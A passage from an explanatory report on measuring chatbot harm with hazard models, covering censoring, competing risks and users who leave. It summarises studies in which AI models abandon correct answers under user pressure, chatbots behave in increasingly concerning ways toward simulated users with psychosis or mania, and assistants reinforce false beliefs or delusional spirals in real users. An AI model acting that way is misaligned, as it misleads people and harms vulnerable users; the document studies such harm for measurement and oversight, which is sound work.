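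Separate weekly estimates are less reliable when incidents are rare. If 4,600 users are at risk in some late week and the hazard is 50 per 100,000, the company should expect 2.3 first incidents but has a 10% chance of seeing none. If it sees none, a model with a separate value for each week would estimate that week's hazard as zero. Grouping late weeks into months, or fitting a smooth curve through them, avoids this. For a new product with plenty of users, separate values for the first few weeks and a curve afterward are probably a good compromise.

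### Model version, user characteristics and amount of use

A model for a chatbot log might be

log(−log(1 − *h*)) = *α*(*t*) + *β*₁ × (model B) + *β*₂ × (under 18) + *β*₃ × log(messages),

where the first two columns are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose *β*₁ comes out at 0.405. Since *e* to the power 0.405 is 1.5, the hazard on model B is 1.5 times the hazard on model A among users of the same age group who are in the same week since sign-up and send the same number of messages. If the hazard on A is 50 per 100,000, it is 75 on B, and the cumulative risk over four weeks rises from 0.20% to 0.30%.

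This comparison does not prove that B caused the difference. If the company moved everyone to B on one day, *β*₁ also includes the effect of anything else that changed around then, such as a new age check or the start of the school year. Moving a random half of users first would separate B's effect from the effects of those other changes.

If each message carries the same small probability *p* of an incident, a user who sends *m* messages has probability (1 − *p*)^*m* of a week without an incident. The model's left-hand side is then log(*m*) plus a constant, so *β*₃, the coefficient on messages, should be about 1. A value of 0.5 would mean that doubling the number of messages raises the weekly hazard by only 41%, so each message from a heavy user carries less risk than one from a light user. This version excludes weeks with no messages, because log(0) is undefined and no incident could have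 occurred.

Including messages also changes what *β*₁ means. If model B is more engaging, people may send more messages and have more incidents as a result. Comparing users who send the same number of messages leaves out that part of the effect. A company should include the column to learn whether B is more dangerous per message, but omit it to learn whether switching to B will harm more users. If the column is included, the previous week's count is better than the current week's, which may include messages sent after the incident.

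da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, fitted a weekly logistic model to a log of similar shape. It covered 32,593 course enrolments at the Open University and had about 775,000 rows, with columns for clicks and for weeks since the student was last active. Their event was withdrawal from the course, so the study is an analogy for incident rates and not evidence about them. The model distinguished well between weeks with and without a withdrawal, but ranking whole enrolments was harder. A student whom the log covers for 30 weeks at a hazard of 1% accumulates a risk of 26%, while one covered for five weeks at 3% accumulates only 14%, even though the second is in more danger in any given week. To compare users, an analyst should therefore calculate cumulative risk over the same number of weeks for everyone.

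To estimate a whole population's risk under model B, the analyst sets the model column to B for every user, calculates each user's cumulative risk from the fitted hazards, and averages the results. This is easy when the other columns hold only facts known at sign-up, such as age group. It is harder when they include message counts, because a user who left in week 3 has no count for week 4. The analyst must then either predict the missing counts or leave that column out.

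### Why a hazard ratio can mislead

A hazard ratio can change over time even if the difference between two models doesn't. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) explain in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* that a comparison of hazards in later periods includes only the people who remain, and that the treatment affects who remains, even in a randomized trial.

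Suppose a company randomly assigns 100,000 new users to each of two models, A and B, and nobody leaves. In each group 1,000 users are vulnerable, and the rest are never at risk. A vulnerable user's hazard is 5% a week on A and 10% on B. The hazard ratio of B to A is 2 in week 1, but it falls to 1.17 by week 11 because more of the vulnerable users on B have already had their first incident. By the end of week 20, 878 users have had an incident on B and 642 on A, yet the hazard ratio for that week is 0.72, which makes B look safer.

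An analyst who looked only at users in their 20th week would choose the wrong model. Comparing cumulative risks from sign-up avoids this mistake. A falling hazard also doesn't mean that a product has become safer for anyone. In this example, each vulnerable user's own hazard stays constant on both models.

### More than one incident per user

The table has no rows for Dana after her first incident, so the models above don't count any later ones. To count them all, a company can include a row for every week she uses the product and replace the yes-or-no column with the number of incidents that week. A count regression, such as Poisson regression, then estimates the expected number of incidents per user-week.

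If the 130 affected users in the cohort have 65 further incidents between them, the total is 195 incidents in about 260,000 user-weeks, or 75 per 100,000. The first-incident hazard remains 50 per 100,000 because the number of affected users is still 130.

The simplest models for repeated events assume that an earlier event does not change the risk of a later one. *A systematic comparison of recurrent event models for application to composite endpoints* calls this a very strong assumption, and it often fails in medicine. *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* cites evidence that patients who have had one asthma attack are more likely to have another. The same is probably true of a chatbot user in a long crisis. An analyst can add a column to the table for previous incidents, or estimate a separate hazard for the second incident among users who have had one. The second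 approach would also show how well the product protects users the company already knows are in danger.

Repeated incidents also make the usual standard errors too small. Suppose a log contains 100 incidents. If they happened to 100 different users, the standard error of the count is about √100 = 10, or 10%. If ten users had ten each, it is about √(10 × 10²) = 32, or 32%. Standard errors *clustered by user* account for this by adding up each user's rows before measuring how much users vary. Most statistical packages offer them, and any model of repeated incidents should use them.

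### Bans, deleted accounts and ordinary departures

Bans and account deletions are *competing events* because the user can no longer have an incident on the product afterward. Including them gives each row three possible outcomes: an incident, a competing event, or neither. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) notes that most statistical software can fit such a model with multinomial logistic regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two outcomes.

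The *cause-specific hazard* of an incident, *h*₁(*t*), is the probability of a first incident in week *t* among users who have so far had neither an incident nor a competing event. Let *h*₂(*t*) be the corresponding hazard of a competing event. The probability of reaching the end of week *t* with neither is now

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*₁(1) − *h*₂(1)) × … × (1 − *h*₁(*t*) − *h*₂(*t*)).

The *cumulative incidence* is the share of users who have had an incident by the end of week *t*:

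*S*(0)*h*₁(1) + *S*(1)*h*₁(2) + … + *S*(*t* − 1)*h*₁(*t*), with *S*(0) = 1.

Each term is the probability of getting through the earlier weeks and then having an incident. This sum is the Aalen–Johansen estimator when it is calculated from the observed fractions.

Suppose the incident hazard is 0.05% a week and 5% of the remaining users close their accounts each week. Treating closed accounts as censored gives a one-year risk of 2.6%. The cumulative incidence is 0.9%, because most people close their accounts before the year is over. If the company halves the closure rate to 2.5% a week, the cumulative incidence rises to 1.4%, even though the weekly hazard hasn't changed.

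Drug trials show how large the difference can be with real data. Stegherr, Schmoor and colleagues (2021), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, examined 186 types of side effect in 17 trials, using the Aalen–Johansen estimate as their benchmark. Their competing events were death and other events that ended the recording of side effects, such as stopping treatment early. Treating these as censoring overstated the risk by a factor of about 1.2 on average, while dividing affected patients by all patients was off by less than 5% on average. But a follow-up SAVVY paper by Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) reports that in the worst cases the censoring method overstated the risk fivefold and the division method understated it threefold. The censoring method also moved 14 of 86 side effects from "common" to "very common", a category that starts at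 10%, so the choice of method can determine whether a rate crosses a fixed limit.

Ordinary departures can be treated as censoring or as competing events. Young and colleagues argue that whether something counts as censoring depends on the question. If a company wants to know the risk of four weeks of use, departures are censoring, because the company wants to know what would have happened if those users had stayed. The answer for the cohort is 0.20%. If the company wants to know what share of the people who sign up will have an incident within four weeks, given that many of them will leave, departures are competing events. The answer is then 0.13%, the figure that was too low for the first question.

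Dividing 130 by 100,000 gives the right cumulative incidence only because the log covers every user's first four weeks. If half of the users had joined two weeks before the log ended, the log would contain about 107 first incidents, and the same division would give 0.11%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate would still be 0.13%, because it treats those users as censored after two weeks. It assumes that people who leave stop using the AI, but someone who leaves could open a second account and have an incident there.

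| Question | Quantity | Answer for the cohort |
|---|---|---|
| How risky is a week of use for someone with no earlier incident? | Weekly hazard | 50 per 100,000 |
| How many incidents are there per week of use, including repeats? | Incidents per user-week | 75 per 100,000 |
| How risky are four weeks of use? | Cumulative risk, with departures as censoring | 0.20% |
| How many users will be harmed within four weeks of signing up? | Cumulative incidence, with departures as competing events | 0.13%, or 130 users |

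A company that expects a million sign-ups can multiply the last figure by ten and plan for about 1,300 affected users in their first four weeks. If every user stayed for all four weeks, the company should expect about 2,000, even though the risk per week of use would be the same.

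## Hazard models fitted to AI test conversations and agent runs

Researchers have fitted hazard models to AI systems in experiments, measuring time in steps or conversational turns instead of weeks. Most of these runs stop at a limit the researcher chose, which avoids the problem of departing users. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to harm among live users of an AI product.

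### Agents that can take a reward early

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses the closest match to a weekly logistic model. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent either claimed a small reward, which ended the run, or waited for a larger one. The researchers treated the claim as the event and runs that lasted all 20 steps as censored. They fitted a logistic regression to data with one row for each step of each run, using a separate baseline for every step.

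Bogdanov and colleagues collected 84,540 runs from eight models. They varied the persona the agent played, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before choosing. The agent claimed early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6%. Bogdanov and colleagues report 17.6%, perhaps because they averaged over experimental conditions instead of runs. About 6% of runs ended with a claim at the first step, and these runs account for over a third of all claims.

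The persona had the largest effect. Compared with playing an adult, playing a child multiplied the odds of a claim at any given step by 8.65, and playing an elderly person multiplied them by 5.6. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, while seeing other agents' choices had no detectable effect. Early claims were common enough that odds ratios overstate the change in the hazard. If an adult persona has a hazard of 5% at some step, an odds ratio of 8.65 gives a child persona a hazard of 31%, about six times as high.

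*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of regression on a similar task. These experiments show that the method works on AI logs, but they don't measure harm, because the rules allowed agents to take the small reward at any time and doing so was at most impatient. Bogdanov and colleagues say that their setting is not a proxy for full deployment.

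### Models that abandon a correct answer

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long nine models kept to a correct answer while a scripted user challenged it. The study began with 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. The user then challenged the model up to eight times. The event was the first answer that contradicted the correct one, and conversations with no such answer in all eight turns were censored. The data covered 36,951 turns.

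Li and colleagues defined the same discrete-time hazard as in the weekly model. Instead of fitting a logistic regression, they compared Cox models with random survival forests, which combine many decision trees, and with *accelerated failure time* models, in which each predictor stretches or shrinks the time until failure. The accelerated models did best. Among pairs of conversations that could be compared, the best accelerated model identified the one that failed sooner about 87% of the time, against 86% for the simpler Cox model. The accelerated models' predicted probabilities were also much closer to what happened. One reason may be that a Cox model assumes a predictor multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn, which was not true of the strongest predictor, a sudden change in meaning from one prompt to the next.

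Sudden changes raised the hazard sharply, but conversations that had accumulated a lot of change by a given turn were less likely to fail. Li and colleagues conclude that models adapt as a conversation develops. Selection could produce the same result, because in conversations that survive several sudden changes, the model was probably sure of its answer from the start. Li and colleagues take the agreement between the Cox and accelerated models as evidence that the effect is real, but selection could affect both.

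They also turned an accelerated model into a monitor. If *S*(*t*) is the probability of getting through turn *t* without a failure, the chance of failing within the next two turns is 1 − *S*(*t* + 2) ÷ *S*(*t*). The monitor raised an alert when this chance passed a threshold chosen on the training data. In 140 conversations held back for testing, it raised an alert before 76% of the 88 failures, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alert in 19% of the 52 conversations that reached the limit without failing. That is only about ten conversations, so the true false-alert rate could plausibly be from 11% to 32%.

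About 67 of the 77 conversations with an alert went on to fail, but this proportion is high because most conversations in the test failed. If only one live conversation in 1,000 failed, and the monitor still flagged 76% of failing conversations and about 19% of the others, it would give 76 correct warnings and about 19,000 false ones per 100,000 conversations. The test was also retrospective, so it can't show whether acting on the alerts would have prevented any failures.

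### Simulated conversations about mental health

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour closer to the harms a company would want to count. A language model played 30 kinds of user, combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance. Each simulated user talked three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations with 6,329 turns. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

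The scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user was prone to mania or psychosis. Weilnhammer and colleagues fitted a linear model to the scores rather than a hazard model, so their result describes the average level of concern at each turn but not the probability that a chatbot's first serious failure happens then.

The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so growing pressure from them may explain part of the rise. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and made the user message before it calmer. The chatbot's new replies scored much lower. Rewriting the chatbot's own reply instead also lowered its scores over the next five turns, so its earlier replies affected its later ones too.

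That first reply scoring 7 or more could serve as the event in a hazard model, and the transcripts and turn scores are public. A hazard model would also avoid a problem with the study's average number of turns until a score of at least 5. Weilnhammer and colleagues entered a 10 for every conversation that never reached that score within ten turns, so the average depends on the turn limit. If half of the conversations reached the score at turn 4 and the others never did, the average would be 7 with a ten-turn limit and 12 with a 20-turn limit, even though the chatbots had behaved identically.

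### Why a pooled hazard can fall

In the earlier example of vulnerable users, the pooled hazard fell even though each person's hazard stayed constant. Researchers have debated whether the same thing happens with AI agents, using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks agents can complete by how long a skilled human would need. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted METR's data well. Ord later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

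In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that hazards fall within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, can produce the same curve as tasks whose hazards fall.

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 tasks once each. Half are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at every step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance at every step. Each run ends only when it fails or reaches step 20.

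| Step | Easy tasks still running | Hard tasks still running | Failures at this step | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,050 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 4,803 | 2,048 | 458 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 4,568 | 671 | 180 | 3.4% |
| 20 | 4,131 | 72 | 56 | 1.3% |

The pooled hazard falls by nearly 90%, although no task becomes safer. Hard tasks fail first, so their share of the remaining runs drops from 50% at step 1 to under 2% at step 20. The same effect occurs in clinical trials. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) gives an example with two genetic groups of patients and says that a hazard should generally be read as the event rate among the survivors at each time, not as a risk shared by every patient.

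The pooled hazard correctly predicts how many of the remaining runs will fail at the next step. Applying the 1.3% to new tasks would be a mistake, because they would start again at 10.5%. A company could make the same mistake with users if it saw few incidents among people in their 20th week and concluded that the product was now safe for newcomers.

The same effect probably explains part of the early spike in the marshmallow experiment. Bogdanov and colleagues classified the stated reasons for 13,780 claims, of which 4,545 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 15 from GPT-4o-mini. As the runs most prone to early claims ended, models and personas less prone to them made up more of the remaining runs. The regression accounts for some of these differences by including columns for model and persona, but the pooled curve does not adjust for them.

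A rising pooled hazard is stronger evidence of a change within runs than a falling one, because mixing runs with constant or falling hazards cannot make the pooled hazard rise. Bogdanov and colleagues found that the hazard for two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, rose again toward the end of the 20 steps. Unless this was chance, at least some runs became more likely to end as they went on.

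### What repeated runs can identify

If the agent attempts every task twice, the results can show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example above, the agent gets through ten steps on 50.6% of single attempts. It does so on both attempts for 41.5% of tasks, compared with the 25.6% expected if all tasks were equally hard. The rate is higher because the easy tasks account for nearly all the double successes.

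Repeated runs of the same task can also show whether the hazard within a task changes. If each task's hazard is constant, two runs of the same task are as likely to both get through ten steps as one run is to get through 20, and in the example both probabilities are 41.5%. More than 41.5% of single runs would get through 20 steps if every task's hazard fell during the run, and fewer would if every task's hazard rose.

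Zhao extends this comparison to hazards that follow a power of time. The hazard within a task is proportional to *t*^(*k* − 1), so it is constant when *k* = 1 and rises when *k* is larger. The probability of succeeding twice on tasks of length *t* then equals the probability of succeeding once on tasks of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. The distance between the two success curves therefore gives *k*, if repeated runs of a task are independent and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

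Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of falling hazards in any of the main analyses. Zhao found some evidence of rising hazards, but it depended on the choice of tasks. In the newer of two data releases, the confidence intervals indicated a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks with lengths based on timed human attempts.

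These comparisons also assume that the first ten steps of a 20-step task are as hard as a ten-step task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Accuracy on the shared steps also fell in three other experiments, one of them with a different model, largely because the longer tasks came with longer lists of numbers.

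Analysts who record the step at which each run fails don't need this assumption, because they can compare two points in the same runs. If hazards had been constant or falling, the share of 48-step runs that were correct to the end would have been at least as high as the probability that two runs of the same chain both got the first 24 steps right. The share was almost 50 percentage points lower, so for at least some chains the risk was greater in the second half.

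A user-week table also records when each first incident happens, but a company cannot rerun the same person's first 20 weeks. Columns such as age group and amount of use account for some of the differences between users, but the table doesn't capture others. Later incidents in the same person are a poor substitute for repeated runs, because the first incident may have changed the risk. Simulated users can repeat their conversations many times, but the result depends on how well they imitate real people.

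### When the user decides where the record ends

The marshmallow experiment capped every run at 20 steps, and the changed-answer experiment capped every run at eight turns, regardless of the run's risk. Runs that reached the limit were therefore censored for a reason unrelated to what would have happened next. A hazard model can safely ignore censoring of this kind.

The mental-health conversations ran for up to ten turns, but the model playing the user could stop earlier if it judged that the chatbot had failed. Later turns would then include fewer conversations that had already gone wrong, so the average score at those turns could be too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked this by continuing 766 conversations to the full ten turns. The average conversation score rose by 0.23 points, or 5.4%, so the early endings made little difference there. A company can't run the same check on live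 users, because it can't make people who have left continue their conversations.

In live use, when a conversation ends can also be related to what the user and the chatbot say. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by their chatbot use. Conversations tended to last substantially longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already attached may both send them and stay longer. Either way, the length of the record is related to its content, and a fixed limit of eight turns prevents this.

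The experiments with fixed limits cannot show how much such endings would bias an estimated hazard in a live product. They also used models that are now well behind the best available, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Studies of live users

Several studies of live users have some of the necessary parts. Ammari and colleagues used the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier, but they modelled the time to each student's last donated message, not the time to any harm. Their Cox model ranked those times with a concordance of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it used 23 predictors for only 36 students, so it would probably do worse on new students.

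*Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) fits a Cox model to live users and treats those who have not yet sought help as censored. It is closer in form to an incident study, but the event it models is seeking help, and Reddit is not an AI product. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a Cox model for AI agents in operation, but labels its survival curves hypothetical.

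Other research examines harm without estimating a hazard. *Beyond Her* (2026) reports that flagged content in conversations with role-play companions usually first appears after some build-up within a session, and that flagged harassment and violence declined over seven days. Moore and colleagues have detailed records of harm, but they selected people because harm had occurred. Calculating a rate would also require comparable records from unharmed users.

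Mengesha and colleagues searched a second incident database for US cases related to their question about self-harm and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. These are also counts of reports, with no measure of exposure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes the evidence on real-world chatbot harm as "largely qualitative, legal, or journalistic".

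AI companies may have fitted unpublished hazard models to their own logs, since they have the linked user histories that such models need.

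## When the users who leave differ from those who stay

A company can get the incident rate wrong even with a complete history for every account. This can happen if the users who leave before any incident would have faced a different risk, had they stayed, than the users who do stay.

### Three kinds of leaving

Users may give up a chatbot for reasons unrelated to risk, such as changing jobs or losing interest. If this happens equally often among users at higher and lower risk, the hazard among those who remain also applies to those who left.

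Leaving may also be related to risk, but only through facts the company has recorded, such as age or amount of use. A model that includes those facts still estimates the hazards correctly, as in the earlier case of heavy users.

Facts recorded at sign-up may not be enough to account for why users leave. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* discusses a Japanese trial of a cholesterol drug in which the records of about 10% of patients ended early, and questions whether facts from the start of the trial could account for those departures. For a chatbot user, signs of distress in week 3 may predict both leaving and risk better than age at sign-up.

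*Informative leaving* is leaving that is related to risk even after accounting for the recorded facts. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of patients who respond poorly to a drug and move to another hospital. When their records end, these patients are more likely than others to stop taking the drug. Similarly, a chatbot user in a worsening crisis might switch to a competitor's product.

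### An example with two groups

Suppose 100,000 people start using a chatbot on the same day. A tenth of them are at high risk and have 410 first incidents per 100,000 user-weeks, while the others have 10. Each group's rate stays constant, but 60% of the remaining high-risk users leave after each week, compared with 20% of the others. Departure rates this high are plausible for a new product. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week.

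| Week | High-risk users at risk | Other users at risk | Expected first incidents | Pooled hazard per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 50.0 | 50 |
| 2 | 3,984 | 71,993 | 23.5 | 31 |
| 3 | 1,587 | 57,588 | 12.3 | 21 |
| 4 | 632 | 46,066 | 7.2 | 15 |

The pooled hazard falls by more than two thirds, though no user's risk changes, because the high-risk share of the at-risk set drops from 10% to 1.4%. The four-week cumulative risk calculated from the last column is 117 per 100,000. If everyone had stayed, 163 high-risk users and 36 others would have had an incident, for a true risk of 199 per 100,000, so the estimate is 41% too low.

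In the earlier example of vulnerable users on two models, the pooled hazard also fell, but the cumulative risk was still correct because nobody left. Here the users who leave differ from those who stay, so the cumulative risk is wrong as well.

The estimate can also be too high. If 20% of the high-risk users and 60% of the others left each week, the pooled hazard would rise from 50 to 82, 132 and then 197 per 100,000. The estimated four-week risk would be 461 per 100,000, more than twice the true figure, and the product would seem to become more dangerous the longer people used it. A rising hazard was good evidence of increasing risk in agent runs with a fixed limit, but it isn't when users can leave.

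### Weighting users by their chance of staying

If the company knows which group each user belongs to, it can use the remaining users to represent similar users who left. This method, called *inverse probability of censoring weighting*, weights each user's row by one divided by the probability that a similar user would still be there.

High-risk users have a 40% chance of staying after each week, so their chance of still being there in week 4 is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Each one who remains is counted as 1 ÷ 0.064 = 15.6 people. Other users have a 0.8³, or 51.2%, chance of still being there, so each counts as 1.95 people. In week 4, the 632 remaining high-risk users represent about 9,880 people and the 46,066 others represent about 89,970, close to the numbers who signed up. Weighting raises that week's hazard from 15 to 49.6 per 100,000. The same calculation in every week gives a four-week risk of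 199 per 100,000, which is correct.

Suppose the company has not recorded each user's group. It knows only that 46.7% of all users stayed until week 4, so it gives each remaining user a weight of 2.14. The weight multiplies both the incidents and the users at risk, so it cancels. The hazard is still 15, and the four-week estimate is still 117.

If the company can identify only half of the high-risk users and mistakes the other half for ordinary ones, weighting raises the estimate to 157, which closes about half of the gap.

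Weighting also makes the estimate less certain. In this example, it raises the standard error of the four-week risk from about 13 to 33 per 100,000, largely because the result depends on two or three incidents among high-risk users in week 4, each counted 15.6 times. By week 10, each remaining high-risk user would stand for about 3,800 people, and only two or three would be left, which is too few for any weighting scheme to produce a reliable estimate of the late hazard.

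### Do people at risk leave sooner or stay longer?

The direction of the bias probably depends on the kind of harm. Someone who becomes attached to a chatbot or comes to share a delusion with it may stay longer, while someone who regrets following its advice may leave.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study behind the 1-in-1,300 figure in the first section, provides some support for both. It covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments, or take over personal decisions. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and reality distortion was the most common.

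Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values. These users often showed signs of regret, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude later told it "it wasn't me".

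Ratings don't measure whether users leave, and people who rate conversations may not be typical of users. The study also analyzed conversations individually rather than following users over time, so it can't show who came back. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret acting on the AI's advice may never return to say so. They found signs of such actions in 0.018% of conversations and consider their estimates of realized harm a likely lower bound.

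Weighting for departures would not recover these cases, because the table already records the user's last week as having no incident, and the evidence that would have corrected that entry never arrived.

Some of the harmed users whom Moore and colleagues studied kept using chatbots, exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months. But someone who quit after one alarming conversation was probably less likely to join such a study. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. In a user-week table, a death like this would look like an ordinary departure unless someone labelled the final conversation as an incident.

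Ordinary differences between users matter too. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the most active Bing Copilot users differed from light users even early on. These differences were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users' histories. Heavy users did more programming and professional writing and less small talk. In the Claude study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. If both patterns hold on the same product, the people who stay longest may face less risk per conversation than those who leave, though they also have more conversations.

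### When a refusal ends the conversation

Safety measures can change who stays. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether people stop sending messages after a chatbot refuses a request. Chatbot replies are partly random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and grant an almost identical one from another. Kireyev used public logs covering 15 models to compare how often people sent another message after each outcome.

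Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data. In seven, refusals reduced the share of people who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of those six had a positive estimate of 8.2 points, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the refused request.

The study measured only the next message in a conversation, so it doesn't show whether refusals make people abandon their accounts. Kireyev cites, however, an earlier study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress.

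The gap between the raw and adjusted figures may be the most useful result for estimating an incident rate. Koala-13b users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after another reply. Adjusting for what they had asked reduced the difference to about 3 points. Kireyev explains that refusals are concentrated among risky prompts, and that people who send those prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model replies. If people who make risky requests also have more incidents, this is the same pattern as in the two-group example.

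The results may differ for consumer products. Kireyev warns that both datasets overrepresent enthusiasts and testers, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that users of one of them, WildChat, most resembled the heaviest users of Copilot. The effect also varied with the users. In WildChat's general traffic, refusals by GPT-4o led to a 7.6-point drop, compared with 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts.

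If refusals do drive high-risk users away, they can distort a comparison between models. Suppose models A and B both have the example's hazards for each kind of user, and 20% of ordinary users leave each model every week. High-risk users also leave A at 20% a week, but B refuses more of their requests, and 60% of them leave each week. The unadjusted four-week risk is 199 per 100,000 for A and 117 for B. An analyst would conclude that the risk to someone who keeps using the model is 41% lower with B, when it is the same with both.

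### Two explanations for the same log

A company that sees the hazard fall from 50 to 15 can't tell from the log alone whether high-risk users are leaving. Imagine a second population of 100,000 people who all have the same risk. They learn to use the chatbot more safely, so each person's hazard falls from 50 per 100,000 in week 1 to 31, 21 and 15 in the next three weeks. About 24% leave after week 1, 22% after week 2 and 21% after week 3, for reasons unrelated to risk. This population would produce the same expected numbers of users, incidents and departures every week as the two-group population, but its true four-week risk is 117 per 100,000 rather than 199.

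Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a second explanation of this kind always exists. In the paper, each animal has a potential time of death from each of several causes, but a researcher sees only the earliest one. For a chatbot user, the two potential times are the week of a first incident and the week of leaving, and the log records whichever comes first.

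Tsiatis showed that for any pattern of observed deaths, some set of *independent* potential times would produce exactly the same pattern. One constructs this set by treating the observed hazard for each cause at each age as the hazard the animal would face if that cause were the only one. The paper on independent censoring cited earlier proves a similar result for records that simply end.

In a numerical example in the paper, the true hazard from one cause of death is constant at 0.1 per unit of time, so 39% of animals would die of it by age 5 if nothing else could kill them. Animals that would have survived this first cause for a long time tend to die early of the other one. An analyst who assumed independence would estimate the risk from the first cause at 53% if the dependence between the causes were weak and 83% if it were stronger, even with perfect data.

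Tsiatis therefore warned against treating a good fit as confirmation that the causes are independent. A larger log doesn't help either, because it reduces random error but both explanations still fit. Correcting for informative leaving requires additional input, such as more facts about the users or an assumption about how leaving and risk are related.

### Using the recorded facts

The dermatology guide recommends finding what predicts loss to follow-up, then checking whether the same factors predict the event. A company can do this by fitting the weekly regression twice to the same table, once for incidents and once for departures. A column that predicts both, such as signs of distress or the number of refusals, belongs in the correction.

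The company can also create new columns from the conversations. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes how a language model and two researchers classified why users stopped in 16,077 logs, mostly from coding assistants. They identified eight reasons, plus an "Unknown" category for endings they could not attribute to the model's behaviour. A company would have to check whether the same things happened in the conversations of users who stayed, because it can't compare the two groups on a column that exists only for those who left.

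If users differ in facts fixed at sign-up, the simplest correction is to group them by those facts and calculate the risk separately for each group. In the example, the four-week risk is 1,630 per 100,000 for high-risk users and 40 for the others. Averaging these in proportion to the groups' shares at sign-up, 10% and 90%, gives an overall risk of 199 per 100,000. Howe, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Selection bias due to loss to follow up in cohort studies*, discuss both this approach, called stratification, and weighting.

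Weighting is more useful when the relevant facts change over time. Suppose model B makes some users more distressed, and distress leads to both incidents and leaving. Adding distress to the incident regression would hide part of B's harm, as adding message counts can. Weighting avoids this by using distress only to predict who leaves.

*Correcting for noncompliance and dependent censoring in an AIDS clinical trial* (Robins and Finkelstein, 2000) applied the method to a trial comparing two drugs for preventing pneumonia in people with AIDS. The standard analysis found no significant difference in survival, but many patients had stopped their assigned drug or switched to the other one. Robins and Finkelstein treated patients as censored when they first stopped or switched, then used health measurements taken during the trial to weight the patients who remained. This analysis produced evidence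 that one of the drugs, bactrim, improved survival.

### How to build the weights and what they assume

Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, set out the steps for a clinical trial, and they carry over easily to a user-week table. The analyst first fits a logistic regression for leaving, with one row per user per week. The fitted model gives each user a probability *p*(*s*) of leaving after week *s*. If departures happen at the end of a week, a user's weight in week *t* is

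*w*(*t*) = 1 ÷ [(1 − *p*(1)) × (1 − *p*(2)) × … × (1 − *p*(*t* − 1))].

The analyst then fits the incident regression with these weights. Xuan and colleagues recommend replacing the 1 in the numerator with the probability that a typical user would have stayed as long, which makes the weights smaller. In week 4 of the example, the largest weight falls from 15.6 to 7.3. This change doesn't affect the estimate if each week has its own hazard, but it can improve precision when the model smooths the hazard over several weeks.

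The method depends on four assumptions:

- The table includes every important fact that affects both leaving and incidents. No statistical test can confirm this.
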